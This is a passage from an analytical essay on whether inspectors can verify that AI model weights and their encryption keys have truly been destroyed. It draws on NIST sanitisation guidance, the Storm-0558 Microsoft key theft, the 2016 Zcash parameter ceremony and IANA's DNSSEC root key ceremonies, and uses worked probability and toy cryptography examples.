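Training checkpoints ordinarily have no such remedy, because engineers can usually read them during training. Drives that encrypted the checkpoints from the first day may themselves satisfy NIST's condition, but they decrypt the data for any authorised user, who can then save it elsewhere. An outside verifier rarely knows what happened during training, and the draft advises against relying on cryptographic erase when a device's history is unknown. The developer's announcement therefore fails because of the old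 readable files, even if no keys are hidden.

### When the owner is the suspect

NIST wrote the guide for an owner who wants the data gone and fears that somebody else will recover it, perhaps by buying a discarded drive. The draft assumes that organisations can correctly identify where their information is and treats that work as outside its scope. This is reasonable for a hospital retiring its disks. But if the owner may be hiding a copy, the verifier needs to find out where the data is, which the guide assumes is already known.

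The draft accepts cryptographic erase when "the organization is confident" that it has protected the keys properly. A dishonest developer can be confident about where all its keys are while keeping a spare in a safe. Better records would help an honest owner avoid forgetting a spare key, but a holder who wants to keep the model will deliberately leave the spare out of the records.

An inspector would not detect the omission from NIST's paperwork. According to BitRaser, a certificate of sanitisation should record the device's maker and serial number, the method, the tool and its version, and the names and signatures of the people who checked the result. This is useful evidence about one device, but the owner decides which devices get certificates. Reading the device afterwards may not help either. Suhler explains that cryptographic erase can invalidate a drive's error-correcting codes, so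 attempts to read it fail and the inspector learns nothing about the data. Chandramouli and colleagues still listed what counts as "proof" of sanitisation as an open question in January 2026, four months after the final guide came out.

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend in the draft that, in the earliest phase of a system's life, organisations identify where their information is. This would also help a verifier who distrusts the developer. An inspector who arrives for the deletion ceremony sees only the copies that the developer chose to list. An inspector who was present when an HSM generated the key, and who has followed each backup since, can check that list against their own. To do the same for the weights, the inspector would have to start before training.

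Newer drives could also let the verifier hold a key of its own and destroy it. L.O.C.K. lets several parties lock the same data, so the drive can decrypt it only if each party supplies an access key. The access keys are encrypted on their way to the drive so that the computer it is attached to can't read them, and the drive never stores them permanently. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026) has since defined multiparty authorisation for drive keys as an industry specification. If the verifier holds one of the access keys, it can end the holder's access to the data on that drive by destroying that key, without having to trust anyone else about whether a copy of the key survives. The holder could still have saved the weights elsewhere while the drive was unlocked. CHIPS Alliance also leaves the drive's ordinary firmware to authorise changes to the locks, so a holder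 who controls that firmware might find a way around them.

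## Microsoft's stolen signing key

A key's owner may be unable to find out how someone copied it, even if they badly want to know. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private security specialists, links the group to China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

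The stolen key was a signing key, which is used to prove identity, not to decrypt data. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that names the user, and signs it with a private key. The mail server checks the signature with the matching public key and opens the mailbox. Anyone with the private key can therefore forge a token for another user without a password. Microsoft meant this key to work only for consumer accounts. But its mail developers wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which accounts a key was valid for, so tokens signed with the key also opened the mailboxes of companies and governments.

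Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It still replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no alarm to warn staff about old keys, so its servers still accepted this one in 2023.

### An alert in someone else's log

On 15 June 2023, the State Department's security staff noticed anomalies in access to its mail. The next day, a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used a log of mailbox access to flag applications that departed from the usual pattern. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

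Few other victims could have done this. Microsoft supplied the log only with a premium licence, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail. The Commerce Department learned of its own intrusion from Microsoft a week later. The department had no log to search for earlier activity, because Microsoft had not collected one for customers without the licence.

Microsoft first suspected infected devices or stolen passwords. On 26 June its investigators found that the intruders' tokens carried valid signatures from the 2016 key, although Microsoft's identity system had never issued the tokens. This mismatch exposed the theft, which had raised no alarm where Microsoft kept the key.

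After Microsoft revoked the key, no legitimate system was signing with it, so any new signature had to come from the intruders. They kept trying to make tokens for a while, and these attempts helped Microsoft work out how far they had got.

### Forty-six hypotheses

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from an insider copying the key when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer breaking the underlying cryptography. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. Nine months later, when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its report, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had found no evidence of a break-in to the signing system or of a malicious insider.

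For a time, Microsoft attributed the theft to a memory dump from a crash of the signing system in April 2021. According to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023), software should have removed the key from the dump, but a fault left it in. Staff then moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging, where automatic scans for secrets missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that network, using token-stealing malware, according to a company spokesperson quoted in TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*. Microsoft had no logs of the theft, but called this the most probable route.

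Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November 2023, but corrected the public account only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. The correction kept a vaguer explanation as the "leading hypothesis", that operational errors let the key leave the secure environment and the group reached it through the engineer's account. The Board found no evidence for that either. It considered an unexplained loss of a key far more serious than an explained one, because the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that allowed it.

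Microsoft's later statements have not settled how the key was stolen. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) described new protections against the attack routes "that we suspect the actor used". By then the company had moved its signing keys into HSMs and other protected environments and was replacing them automatically. btw.media's retrospective analysis, *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure that made cloud identity*, also describes the route as unknown.

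This is discouraging for a verifier. Microsoft wanted to find out how the key was stolen, and it could search its whole network and question its own staff. An arms-control inspector would have less access and might face a holder who wanted the search to fail. If the group did take the key in 2021, the group's copy also went unnoticed for about two years.

However, Microsoft failed partly because it had not kept the logs that might have settled the question. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies log all access to private keys and keep those logs until at least two years after the key was last in use. For a key created in 2016 and still in use in 2023, that means at least nine years of logs. With such logs, and a key that an HSM had generated and never exported, Microsoft could probably have ruled out many of its 46 hypotheses. A physical attack on the HSM or a flaw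 in its design would have remained possible. The case therefore shows how hard it is to reconstruct the history of a badly documented key, but it is weaker evidence about keys that inspectors have tracked from the start.

### Decryption needs nobody's permission

A signing key is useful only if another computer accepts its signatures, so Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, which kept records. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recreated the later steps of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the mailbox log.

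Someone who has a content key and the encrypted weights can decrypt them on a computer that has never been online. At two gigabytes a second, decrypting a terabyte takes a little over eight minutes. No outside server receives a request, and no public ledger shows a discrepancy, as one might if someone forged coins in a cryptocurrency.

A key server restores some of the protection, because a thief who sent it forged attestations would, much like Storm-0558, be presenting forgeries to a service that keeps a log. The verifier could check each release of the key against the inventory of approved chips and look for requests that no approved chip had made. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google uses a similar check for logins, recording many of the credentials it issues in a database so that it can recognise one it did not issue. But the key server's log covers only requests to the server,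 and someone who has a readable copy of the content key has no reason to contact the server again.

The two kinds of key also differ in what an owner can do after a theft. Microsoft revoked the signing key by making its services stop accepting it. Storm-0558 presumably still has the key but can no longer use it to get into anything. The revocation took several steps, but Microsoft owned all the systems that had to change. The Board dates the first step to 24 June, while btw.media, relaying Microsoft's chronology, lists four between 26 June and 3 July, including blocks on renewing tokens and on using those already issued. The group almost immediately turned to phishing (tricking people into giving up their login details), which suggests that the revocation worked.

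Nobody can revoke a decryption key in this way, because decryption involves no server that could refuse the key. Anyone who has both the key and the old encrypted file can still decrypt the weights. Similarly, revoking Microsoft's signing key stopped the group from downloading more emails, but the group kept the ones it already had.

### Rotation and the forgotten backup

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends rotating keys (replacing them at intervals) frequently and automatically, for example every month, to limit how long a stolen key is useful. This works for signing keys because the servers stop accepting the old key. For encrypted weights, the holder also has to change the files.

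Rotating only the wrapping key is cheap, but it does nothing against someone who already has the content key. To make a stolen content key useless, the holder must:

1. generate a new content key;
2. decrypt the weights and encrypt them again under the new key, preferably inside protected hardware, because this step makes them readable;
3. send the new encrypted file to every site that needs it;
4. destroy every copy of the old encrypted file.

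The first three steps produce a new file that the old key cannot open. Only the fourth deals with the files that it can.

Suppose a developer has three copies of a model encrypted under the same content key, two in its own data centres and one backup at a storage company. In March an employee photographs the key. In June the developer becomes suspicious, re-encrypts the weights under a new key, and replaces the copies in both data centres. The engineer who arranged the backup has left, and nobody remembers it. The old key can't decrypt the two new files, but it still decrypts the backup. If the employee can get hold of the backup, they will have the same model that runs in the data centres.

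If the developer had remembered the backup and destroyed it, and no other old copies remained, the key in the photograph would have decrypted nothing, even if nobody ever learned of the photograph. Rotating keys can therefore make a leaked key harmless, but only if the developer finds and destroys every file encrypted with it. The developer then has to search for terabyte files instead of a 32-byte secret, and files that large are easier to track on a monitored network.

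Rotation also helps against a thief when some old files survive, because the stolen key has to match the file. Suppose the developer uses a new content key each month for a year, and one encrypted file from a random month goes missing. A thief who has copied one month's key, also at random, has a 1 in 12 chance of having the key that opens it. The developer must destroy the retired keys, since an archive of all twelve would open any missing file. If the developer improves the model after rotating the key, the old key does not open the improved version.

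A dishonest holder who keeps an old file and its key still has a matching pair. The holder also carries out the rotation, so unless inspectors have tracked the old files from the beginning, the rotation may only give them a false sense of progress.

### Traces of a hidden model in use

Decryption may leave no trace that outsiders can see, but running the model takes hardware and electricity, and its outputs may reach other people. The hardware, electricity use and outputs could each provide different evidence of a hidden copy.

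Sales records and inventories can show that chips are missing, but not which model those chips are running, if any. A holder with 10,000 declared chips may not need any undeclared ones, because a dozen or so declared chips could run the hidden model between other jobs, and the inventory would show nothing missing. To catch this, the verifier would have to check what the declared chips are running, as Cankaya proposes.

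An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so the thirteen needed to hold a one-terabyte model draw about 9 kilowatts, a little more than a typical home charger for an electric car. Cooling and other equipment add to this, but an electricity company would have no reason to notice. Ten thousand chips draw 7 megawatts before cooling, which is much harder to hide. Power use can therefore reveal a large secret data centre, but it is nearly useless for finding a small one and gives little information about which model is running.

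Outputs are the best evidence of which model someone is running. If a suspicious service appears online, an investigator can put the same questions to it and to the declared model, then compare the answers. The comparison is more precise if both systems report the probabilities of possible next words. A close match suggests the same weights or a modified version of them, although a different model trained to imitate the first could also look similar. The match would not show whether someone had copied the key or had saved readable weights before encryption. A developer could also make the weights slightly different at each site, so that investigators could trace a stolen copy to its source. A dishonest developer would know about these marks and could avoid them.

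Investigators may never see any outputs from a model used privately. A government could use a hidden model to write software or plan research and show outsiders only the finished work. Microsoft believes that even Storm-0558 chose its targets selectively to lower the risk of detection. The group rented a server from an American company, and the US government used legal process to obtain a copy of the disk. If a state ran a hidden model in its own building, foreign courts could not seize the hardware.

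The absence of any sign of use is therefore weak evidence that no copy exists. Let *d* be the chance that, if there is a hidden copy, someone uses it and gets caught within a year. If false alarms are rare, then after a year without an alarm

odds of a hidden copy = odds before × (1 − *d*).

Suppose the verifier starts with a 20 per cent suspicion. If *d* is 80 per cent, as it might be for a thief who sells access to the model openly, a quiet year reduces the suspicion to about 5 per cent. If *d* is 2 per cent, as it might be for a state that uses the model sparingly on its own chips, the suspicion falls only to 19.7 per cent.

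## The Zcash ceremony

In October 2016 the founders of Zcash, a cryptocurrency, had to persuade strangers that nobody had kept a copy of a short secret. Their problem closely resembles the verifier's, because copying the secret would have left no trace in the original, and anyone with a copy could have forged coins that looked exactly like real ones.

Zcash can hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment, so users can't check these details on a public ledger as Bitcoin users can. For hidden payments, it relies on zk-SNARKs, short mathematical proofs that a payment follows the rules. Making and checking these proofs requires a set of public parameters. *The Design of the Ceremony*, by Electric Coin Company, the firm that launched Zcash, compares generating these parameters to generating a public and a private key, then keeping the public one and destroying the private one. Anyone with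 the private key, which the organisers called "toxic waste", could create coins out of nothing, but could not steal coins or see other people's payments.

### Six shares

On the weekend of 22 October, Zooko Wilcox, the company's chief executive, and five people he had chosen each generated a random share of the private key, at six separate locations. They used their shares in a joint calculation that produced the public parameters, then deleted the shares. The whole private key never existed in one place. Rebuilding it would have taken all six shares, so one successful deletion was enough to prevent that, which is known as the one-honest-participant guarantee.

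*Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* (Bottinelli, 2020) explains the mathematics with a toy example in which each participant builds on the previous one's result. Here is a similar example with three participants. All results are remainders after division by 23, and everyone knows the starting number, 2.

1. Alice picks the secret number 3 and publishes 2^3 = 8.
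2. Bob picks 7, raises Alice's result to that power and publishes 8^7 = 12.
3. Carol picks 5 and publishes 12^5 = 18.

The final public value, 18, is the remainder when 2^(3 × 7 × 5) is divided by 23. These remainders repeat every 11 powers of 2, so the exponent 105 gives the same remainder as 6. The number 6 is the complete secret, and none of the three ever calculated it. If Carol deletes her 5, Alice and Bob can multiply their own numbers, but the secret could still be anything from 1 to 10, depending on what Carol picked. They could try all ten here, but real ceremonies use such large numbers that nobody knows a practical way to work back from the public value to the exponent.

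The actual parameters also contain the square and higher powers of the secret in the exponent. Participants can add their shares to these in the same way, since (*abc*)² = *a*²*b*²*c*². Bottinelli notes that a dishonest participant could submit a value that doesn't match the square of their share, but that the others can detect this mathematically.

Carol could also cheat by ignoring Alice and Bob and publishing 2^5, and then she alone would know the whole secret. To prevent this, participants in the 2016 ceremony had to commit to their shares at the start. Participants in later ceremonies published their contributions, so anyone could check that each one built on the last.

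### Foil, discs and a blowtorch

Each participant bought a new computer and removed its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios before switching it on for the first time. This machine held the share and never connected to a network. A second computer exchanged messages with the other participants over the internet, and the participant carried data between the two on DVDs.

Nobody can overwrite this type of DVD, so even an intruder who took over the offline machine could not have erased the discs' record of the messages that reached it. If someone later discovers a flaw in the DVD drives, investigators can check the discs for data that exploits it. The organisers also computed a chain of hashes over all the messages, posted it on Twitter and the Internet Archive, and time-stamped it in the Bitcoin blockchain. If anyone later altered the messages, they would no longer match the published chain.

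One of the six was Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had criticised the project. He ran his part of the calculation in a rented car while driving through British Columbia, with the offline computer in a box lined with aluminium foil. He then took the computer apart and blackened its electronics with a propane torch. Todd had argued that some participants should destroy their machines and others should keep theirs for investigators. Burning a computer destroys any share left in its memory, but also any sign that someone had tampered with it. An inspector who watches a machine crush an HSM faces the same trade-off.

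Wilcox had secretly hired the security firm NCC Group to run another of the six stations and to attack a copy of its offline computer. Electric Coin Company's *Ceremony Audit Results* reports that only one attack extracted anything from the copy's memory, and it recovered only part of the contents. That attack used direct memory access, a feature that lets a device plugged into certain ports, such as FireWire, read memory without going through the processor. NCC recommended that the software check for such ports before generating a share. On the computer used in the ceremony, NCC found no malicious programs and no attempts to use a network, and it concluded that nobody had compromised the machine. Electric Coin Company conceded that audits "cannot prove the absence of compromise". NCC examined only one of the six stations, but the guarantee holds if at least one station was sound.

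Outside observers could verify much less. IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story* is by a reporter who spent the weekend in Wilcox's hotel room. She could vouch that the computer was new, that no intruder touched it while she watched, and that its memory chips were smashed and burned in a fire pit. But she could not audit the software, which the organisers had not yet published. On the first evening, her phone began playing the audio of the participants' video call, although she had not knowingly joined it. No explanation was found when the phone was first examined. Eran Tromer, one of the protocol's inventors, had once used a phone's microphone to steal a key from the faint noises of a nearby laptop. He thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could have done so during the ceremony.

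### When six participants count as one

Suppose each participant has a 20 per cent chance of failing, whether by keeping the share, leaking it or losing it to a thief. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is

0.2^6 = 0.000064,

or about 0.006 per cent. Now add a 5 per cent chance that something makes all six fail together, such as a secret agreement. The chance that someone can rebuild the private key becomes

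0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000064 ≈ 0.0501,

or just over 5 per cent. Almost all of the risk now comes from the common cause, and adding more participants who share it would hardly help. If the six are really a single group with a 20 per cent chance of deciding to cheat, the risk is 20 per cent, and five of them add no protection.

The organisers admitted that they could not prove to outsiders that this had not happened. In the Electric Coin Company's account, Wilcox writes that all six could have staged the whole event, including the video footage, and secretly combined their shares. He had picked people he trusted, but a stranger had no reason to share his trust. Todd called it "IMPOSSIBLE" for the participants to prove that they had not colluded. The impossibility argument about copying thus applies to a group as well as to a single holder. Including a known critic made a conspiracy less plausible,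 but it was evidence only for people who believed the critic.

The six could also have failed together without conspiring, because they all ran the same software. In a later talk, *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, Todd objected that they were therefore not six independent parties. The software was built on a ready-made version of Linux containing hundreds of megabytes of programs that nobody could reasonably check. The team had compiled the software with a compiler released only the day before. People who tried to rebuild the disc from its source code, to check that it matched, ran into a broken link. The build instructions also specified the "stable" version of the compiler rather than a particular release, so a later attempt could produce a different disc.

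Malicious software could have chosen shares that looked random but that its author could calculate again, without needing to get them out of the offline computers. Deleting or burning the shares would not have prevented this. Todd took down his original write-up because of the unanswered questions about the software, and wrote that they made his involvement pointless. His criticism shows that nobody had established that the participants were independent, although it is not evidence that the software was malicious. The surviving discs still allow an audit, and NCC found nothing suspicious when it examined its own. Bottinelli recommends that participants in future ceremonies use separately written programs and different types of computer.

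Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, criticised the organisers for keeping the plans secret, telling IEEE Spectrum that only the shares should have needed secrecy. Wilcox's team kept the software secret until the ceremony was over, which gave attackers less time to prepare but left almost no one outside the company able to look for mistakes. A state that joined a ceremony with a rival would be unlikely to accept this secrecy.

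Later ceremonies solved much of the collusion problem by letting more people take part. Zcash's next ceremonies, Powers of Tau and Sapling, used a protocol that lets participants come and go without restarting the calculation. The first phase, Powers of Tau, produces values that many projects can reuse. Todd recalled about 60 participants instead of six. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) reports 141,416 contributions to a similar ceremony for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network, over 208 days in 2023.

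If each contribution had an independent 20 per cent chance of failing, the probability that all of them failed would have more than 98,000 zeros after the decimal point. The contributions were probably not independent, since one person could make several and many people may have used the same software. The greater benefit of an open ceremony is that a sceptic can take part. Someone who writes their own program, generates a share and deletes it does not need to trust that any of the other 141,415 shares were deleted.

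### A flaw that made the secret unnecessary

Even perfect deletion of the private key would not have ruled out counterfeiting. The Electric Coin Company (2019) disclosed that one of its cryptographers, Ariel Gabizon, had found a flaw in the underlying proof system in March 2018. The published procedure for generating the parameters also produced some unneeded numbers. Anyone who had them could turn a valid proof into a convincing proof of a false statement, and so create unlimited coins without the private key.

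The software left these numbers out of the parameters that users downloaded, but they appeared in the full transcript of the ceremony, which the company had published as evidence of good conduct. Andrew Miller, one of the six participants, said they had been lucky. In a tweet quoted in Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019), he said the risk would have been much higher if they had distributed the transcript better.

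The company deleted the transcript from its website and claimed the deletion was accidental. One employee still had a backup. For a while he kept an encryption key and Wilcox kept the storage device in a safe deposit box, and they later destroyed the backup. But the same information survived on the participants' DVDs, and the company used them to rebuild the transcript after fixing the flaw in October 2018. Destroying the backup had only made the material harder to get, as destroying a content key does when readable weights survive elsewhere.

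The 2018 fix also moved the old system to new parameters. Even if someone had kept the private key from 2016, they could no longer use it to forge anything, because the network now rejects proofs made under the old parameters. Like Microsoft's signing key, it was useful only as long as other people's computers accepted its results.

### Counting coins at the door

Wilcox had promised in 2016 to push for a check that could reveal counterfeiting by any method. Zcash keeps its hidden coins in "shielded pools". Payments inside a pool are secret, but every amount that enters or leaves is public. If more coins leave than entered, some must have been counterfeit. Electric Coin Company's *Turnstile Enforcement Against Counterfeiting* describes a rule under which the network refuses any withdrawal that would make a pool's public total negative.

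Suppose users have put 1,000 coins into a pool, and a forger creates 200 more inside it and withdraws them. The pool's public total falls to 800, which looks normal. The real owners still believe they have 1,000 coins, but once they have withdrawn 800, the network blocks the rest. The rule limits how many coins can circulate outside the pool, but it reveals the forgery late, and honest users bear the loss. In *How does turnstile defense against counterfeiting work*, a Zcash forum discussion, one contributor adds that a sensible forger would withdraw the coins gradually to avoid crashing the price before selling them.

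Zcash eventually dropped the private key. According to Zcash's *Network Upgrade Guide*, the sixth major upgrade, NU5, moved the currency to a proof system called Halo, which needs no trusted setup. A new pool called Orchard opened under this system in May 2022, and because it required no secret, nobody had to prove that one had been deleted.

Orchard also had a counterfeiting flaw. Taylor Hornby, a security researcher using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, found it on 29 May 2026, according to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026). Developers fixed it within days, but it had existed for four years. They believe nobody exploited it, because finding it took rare skill, but cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone did.

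In July 2026 the developers opened another pool, Ironwood, and restricted Orchard to withdrawals. According to Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*, Wilcox distinguished between showing that nobody ever created counterfeit coins and showing that the current supply is sound. The new rules establish only the second. About 4.5 million coins had legitimately entered Orchard, so no more than that can leave. Any excess must stay in Orchard, where nobody can spend it privately any more.

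This would be attractive for hidden models because it would make a copy harmless without anyone having to prove that none exists. But a hidden model, unlike a forged coin, doesn't need a network to accept it and is useful on any suitable computer. The closest equivalent is Cankaya's proposal to monitor declared chips and their sites, which would miss a copy on undeclared chips.

### A key that has to be used again

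Two rival states could adapt the ceremony to generate a content key. Each would create 256 random bits and commit to them, so that neither could choose its bits after seeing the other's. A protected device would then combine the two strings, setting each bit of the key to 1 where they differ and to 0 where they match. If either string is random and secret, knowing only the other reveals nothing about the key. This would prevent a holder from writing down the key on a laptop before loading it into an HSM.

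Rival states may meet the requirement for one honest participant better than the Zcash participants did. All six Zcash participants could have grown rich by colluding, and one man had chosen them. A state that fears its rival's hidden models has a strong reason not to give that rival its share, and it does not need to trust the other participants with theirs. It might want a copy of the rival's weights, but it could not decrypt them with its own share alone.

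However, both states must trust the device that combines the strings. The Zcash participants never needed such a device, because the parameters they produced were useful without the private key. Nobody had a legitimate use for that key after the weekend in October, but a content key must be available in readable form whenever a machine encrypts or decrypts the weights.

A jointly generated wrapping key avoids part of this problem. In the earlier example, the public value 18 can serve as a public wrapping key, with the shares 3, 7 and 5 still held by Alice, Bob and Carol. To wrap a content key, here the number 10, the holder picks a random number, say 4, and publishes two values (again as remainders after division by 23):

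2^4 = 16 and 10 × 18^4 = 17.

To unwrap the content key, Alice raises 16 to the power of 3 and gets 2. Bob raises 2 to the power of 7 and gets 13, and Carol raises 13 to the power of 5 and gets 4. Dividing 17 by 4 under the same arithmetic gives 10, the content key. The three have used the private wrapping key without assembling it. Each could also refuse to cooperate unless the request came from an approved chip.

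The states cannot delete their shares, though, because they need them whenever a new chip has to unwrap the content key. Todd's job was finished once he had burned his computer, but a state has to guard its share for as long as anyone needs to unwrap the key. If it destroyed the share, it would lock everyone out of the weights, unless the parties had used threshold sharing to allow for lost shares.

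The longer wait weakens the guarantee. Suppose six parties each have a 5 per cent chance per year of leaking their share, independently of the others. The chance that all six shares leak in the first year is about 1 in 64 million. Over ten years, each party has a 40 per cent chance of a leak, and the chance that all six have leaked rises to about 1 in 240. The parties can reduce this risk by periodically changing their shares without changing the combined key. For example, Alice can multiply her share by a random number while Bob divides his by it. A thief then needs all the shares from the same period, provided that the parties delete the old ones.

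Guarding the shares also does not protect the content key once the parties have unwrapped it for a chip. A holder who can extract the key from that chip no longer needs the other participants.

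## The internet's root key and its witnessed ceremonies

The keepers of the internet's root key, unlike the Zcash participants, have to use their secret for years, as the holder of encrypted weights would. They still have to convince strangers that every copy is where it should be.

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Internet providers and large companies run resolvers, which look up each name in steps, starting from the root zone, a list of the operators of .org, .jp and the other top-level domains. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so resolvers can recognise forged answers. The root Key Signing Key (KSK) is at the top of this chain of signatures. It signs the Zone Signing Key, which the American company Verisign uses to sign the root zone every day.

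Resolvers keep the public half of the KSK as their starting point for trust. Anyone with a copy of the private half could sign a working key of their own and, if they could also intercept a victim's traffic, forge answers for any domain that DNSSEC protects. They would need to copy only 128 bytes, because one of the key's two prime factors is enough to rebuild the private half from the public half.

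The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which the non-profit ICANN runs, keeps the KSK in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the ceremonies, usually four a year, at which staff have used the key since June 2010. At a typical ceremony, they take an HSM out of its safe, sign the working keys that Verisign will need for three months, and lock the HSM away again.

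### What outsiders can check

IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* allows staff to generate a root key only at a ceremony planned in advance, and to export it from an HSM only for distribution and backup. Each site has its own seven "crypto officers", volunteers from organisations independent of ICANN and Verisign, and three of them are needed to activate an HSM that holds the key. Slides by one officer, Ondřej Filip, show the layers of security: a ceremony room, a safe room, separate safes for equipment and credentials, and deposit boxes for the officers' credentials. When IANA generated a new key in April 2023, 19 people took three and a half hours to work through the ceremony's script.

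IANA then publishes the evidence. For the February 2026 ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) provides the planned script, the script as annotated that day, footage from three cameras, the signing computer's operating system, and logs from the computer and the HSM.

Between ceremonies, each HSM stays in a numbered tamper-evident bag. Andres Pavez, ICANN's cryptographic key manager, estimated in a mailing-list exchange archived by ICANN (2024) that participants spend about 80 per cent of a ceremony demonstrating the chain of custody. The newer HSMs also have an electronic seal. Before going into storage, each one outputs a random string and a fingerprint calculated from that string and the device's secrets, firmware, settings and permanent memory. If the fingerprint does not match at the next ceremony, the device wipes its keys.

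A viewer can therefore follow one particular box from ceremony to ceremony. The protection is weaker against IANA, which controls the building and the cameras. IANA also keeps the officers' credentials in a safe next to the one with the HSMs, and the officers take home only the keys to their deposit boxes. A dishonest operator could drill the deposit boxes open, but it would have to explain the broken locks and bags at the next ceremony.

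The attendance rules have already had to be relaxed once. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that remote attendance replaced in-person ceremonies during the pandemic. IANA also held fewer ceremonies, and signed nine months' worth of working keys at a time in April 2020 and February 2021.

### A key that could not change devices

IANA used to keep the root key in a model of HSM called the Keyper. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (April 2023) announced that the manufacturer was leaving the business. The Keyper could not transfer a private key to another maker's device. An inspector would welcome this restriction because it keeps the key within one family of devices, but it meant that IANA would need a new key to switch to another maker's HSM.

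Two weeks later IANA nevertheless generated a key for the Keypers, KSK-2023, which it had planned to use from about 2025 to 2029. IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans* soon warned that it would probably abandon this key, but would keep it in case the search for new hardware took too long. In April 2024 IANA generated a replacement, KSK-2024, in a different model, Thales's Luna USB HSM 7.

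Resolvers around the world then needed the new public key. IANA added it to the root zone in January 2025, and after some 500 days more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their settings trusted it, according to Wessels and Arends. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* confirms that KSK-2024 replaced KSK-2017 on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected. It intends to revoke KSK-2017 on 11 January 2027.

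The change took three and a half years from the manufacturer's announcement. An AI developer could replace its HSMs much faster. The new HSM would generate its own wrapping key, and the old one would wrap the content key with the public half of that key. As with content keys wrapped for AI chips, inspectors would have to check that each public key belonged to a declared device. The Keyper's awkward restriction made that check unnecessary for devices from other makers.

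### Counting the authorised copies

IANA needs several copies of each key because a fire or a failed HSM could destroy a single copy. The agenda in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024) covers generating KSK-2024 and introducing two signing modules for Culpeper and four backup modules, two for each site. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54* (2024) records that staff set up two more signing modules at El Segundo in July 2024 and brought in that site's backups. They added another backup module there in February 2026. At least nine devices should therefore hold the current key.

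| Key | Authorised copies | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSK-2024 | Luna signing modules 9 and 10 at each site | 4 | Ceremony agendas and recordings |
| KSK-2024 | Luna backup modules | At least 5 | Ceremony agendas and recordings |
| KSK-2017 | Keyper modules 7 and 8 at each site | 4 | Logs of each module in use at ceremonies while this was the signing key |
| KSK-2017 | Encrypted backups on smartcards | 4, if staff followed the policy | Written policy |
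| KSK-2023 | Keyper modules and smartcards | Uncertain | Statements that IANA kept the key, and a plan to destroy it in 2027 |

The smartcard figure comes from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2023), which requires two cards for each site. The cards contain the root key encrypted with a wrapping key called the storage master key.

Seven more volunteers, the recovery key share holders, guard against the loss of both sites' credentials. They have no copy of the root key. For the Keyper modules, any five holders can together supply the storage master key, which opens a smartcard backup. For the Luna modules, they hold credentials that allow one module to copy a key to another. An inspector has to count these cards too, including old ones. In April 2024 IANA replaced two of the seven holders and reissued the credentials, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024),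 so the inspector would need to know what happened to the earlier set.

It is also unclear how easily someone could make more credentials. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement*, the planning paper for the new devices, contradicts itself. One passage allows staff to duplicate the Luna credentials at any time, while another rules out duplication after the initial set-up.

The evidence in the table varies in strength. A module that produced a valid root signature must have held the key, so a signing log is strong evidence of a copy. An agenda is weaker evidence because it shows only what staff intended to do. Neither rules out a copy on another device. To rule that out, a verifier depends on the chain of custody and on the module's record of each time it copied the key.

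### What the destroyed modules had held

IANA destroyed modules 5E and 6E at Culpeper in spring 2026 and modules 5W and 6W at El Segundo that summer. Its *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) and *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) include certificates of destruction for the modules' critical components, along with the usual footage and logs.

All four destroyed modules were Keypers, and all four had almost certainly held KSK-2017. The evidence is strongest for 5E. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 51* (2023) includes a log of that module signing the working keys for early 2024, when KSK-2017 was the only root key in service. Modules 7E and 8E signed the same keys that day, so they already had copies of KSK-2017. For the other three, the evidence is a staff member's message in the mailing-list archive of ICANN (2024). It describes modules 5 and 6 at both sites as ageing units that IANA had to replace so that its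 hardware would outlast KSK-2017.

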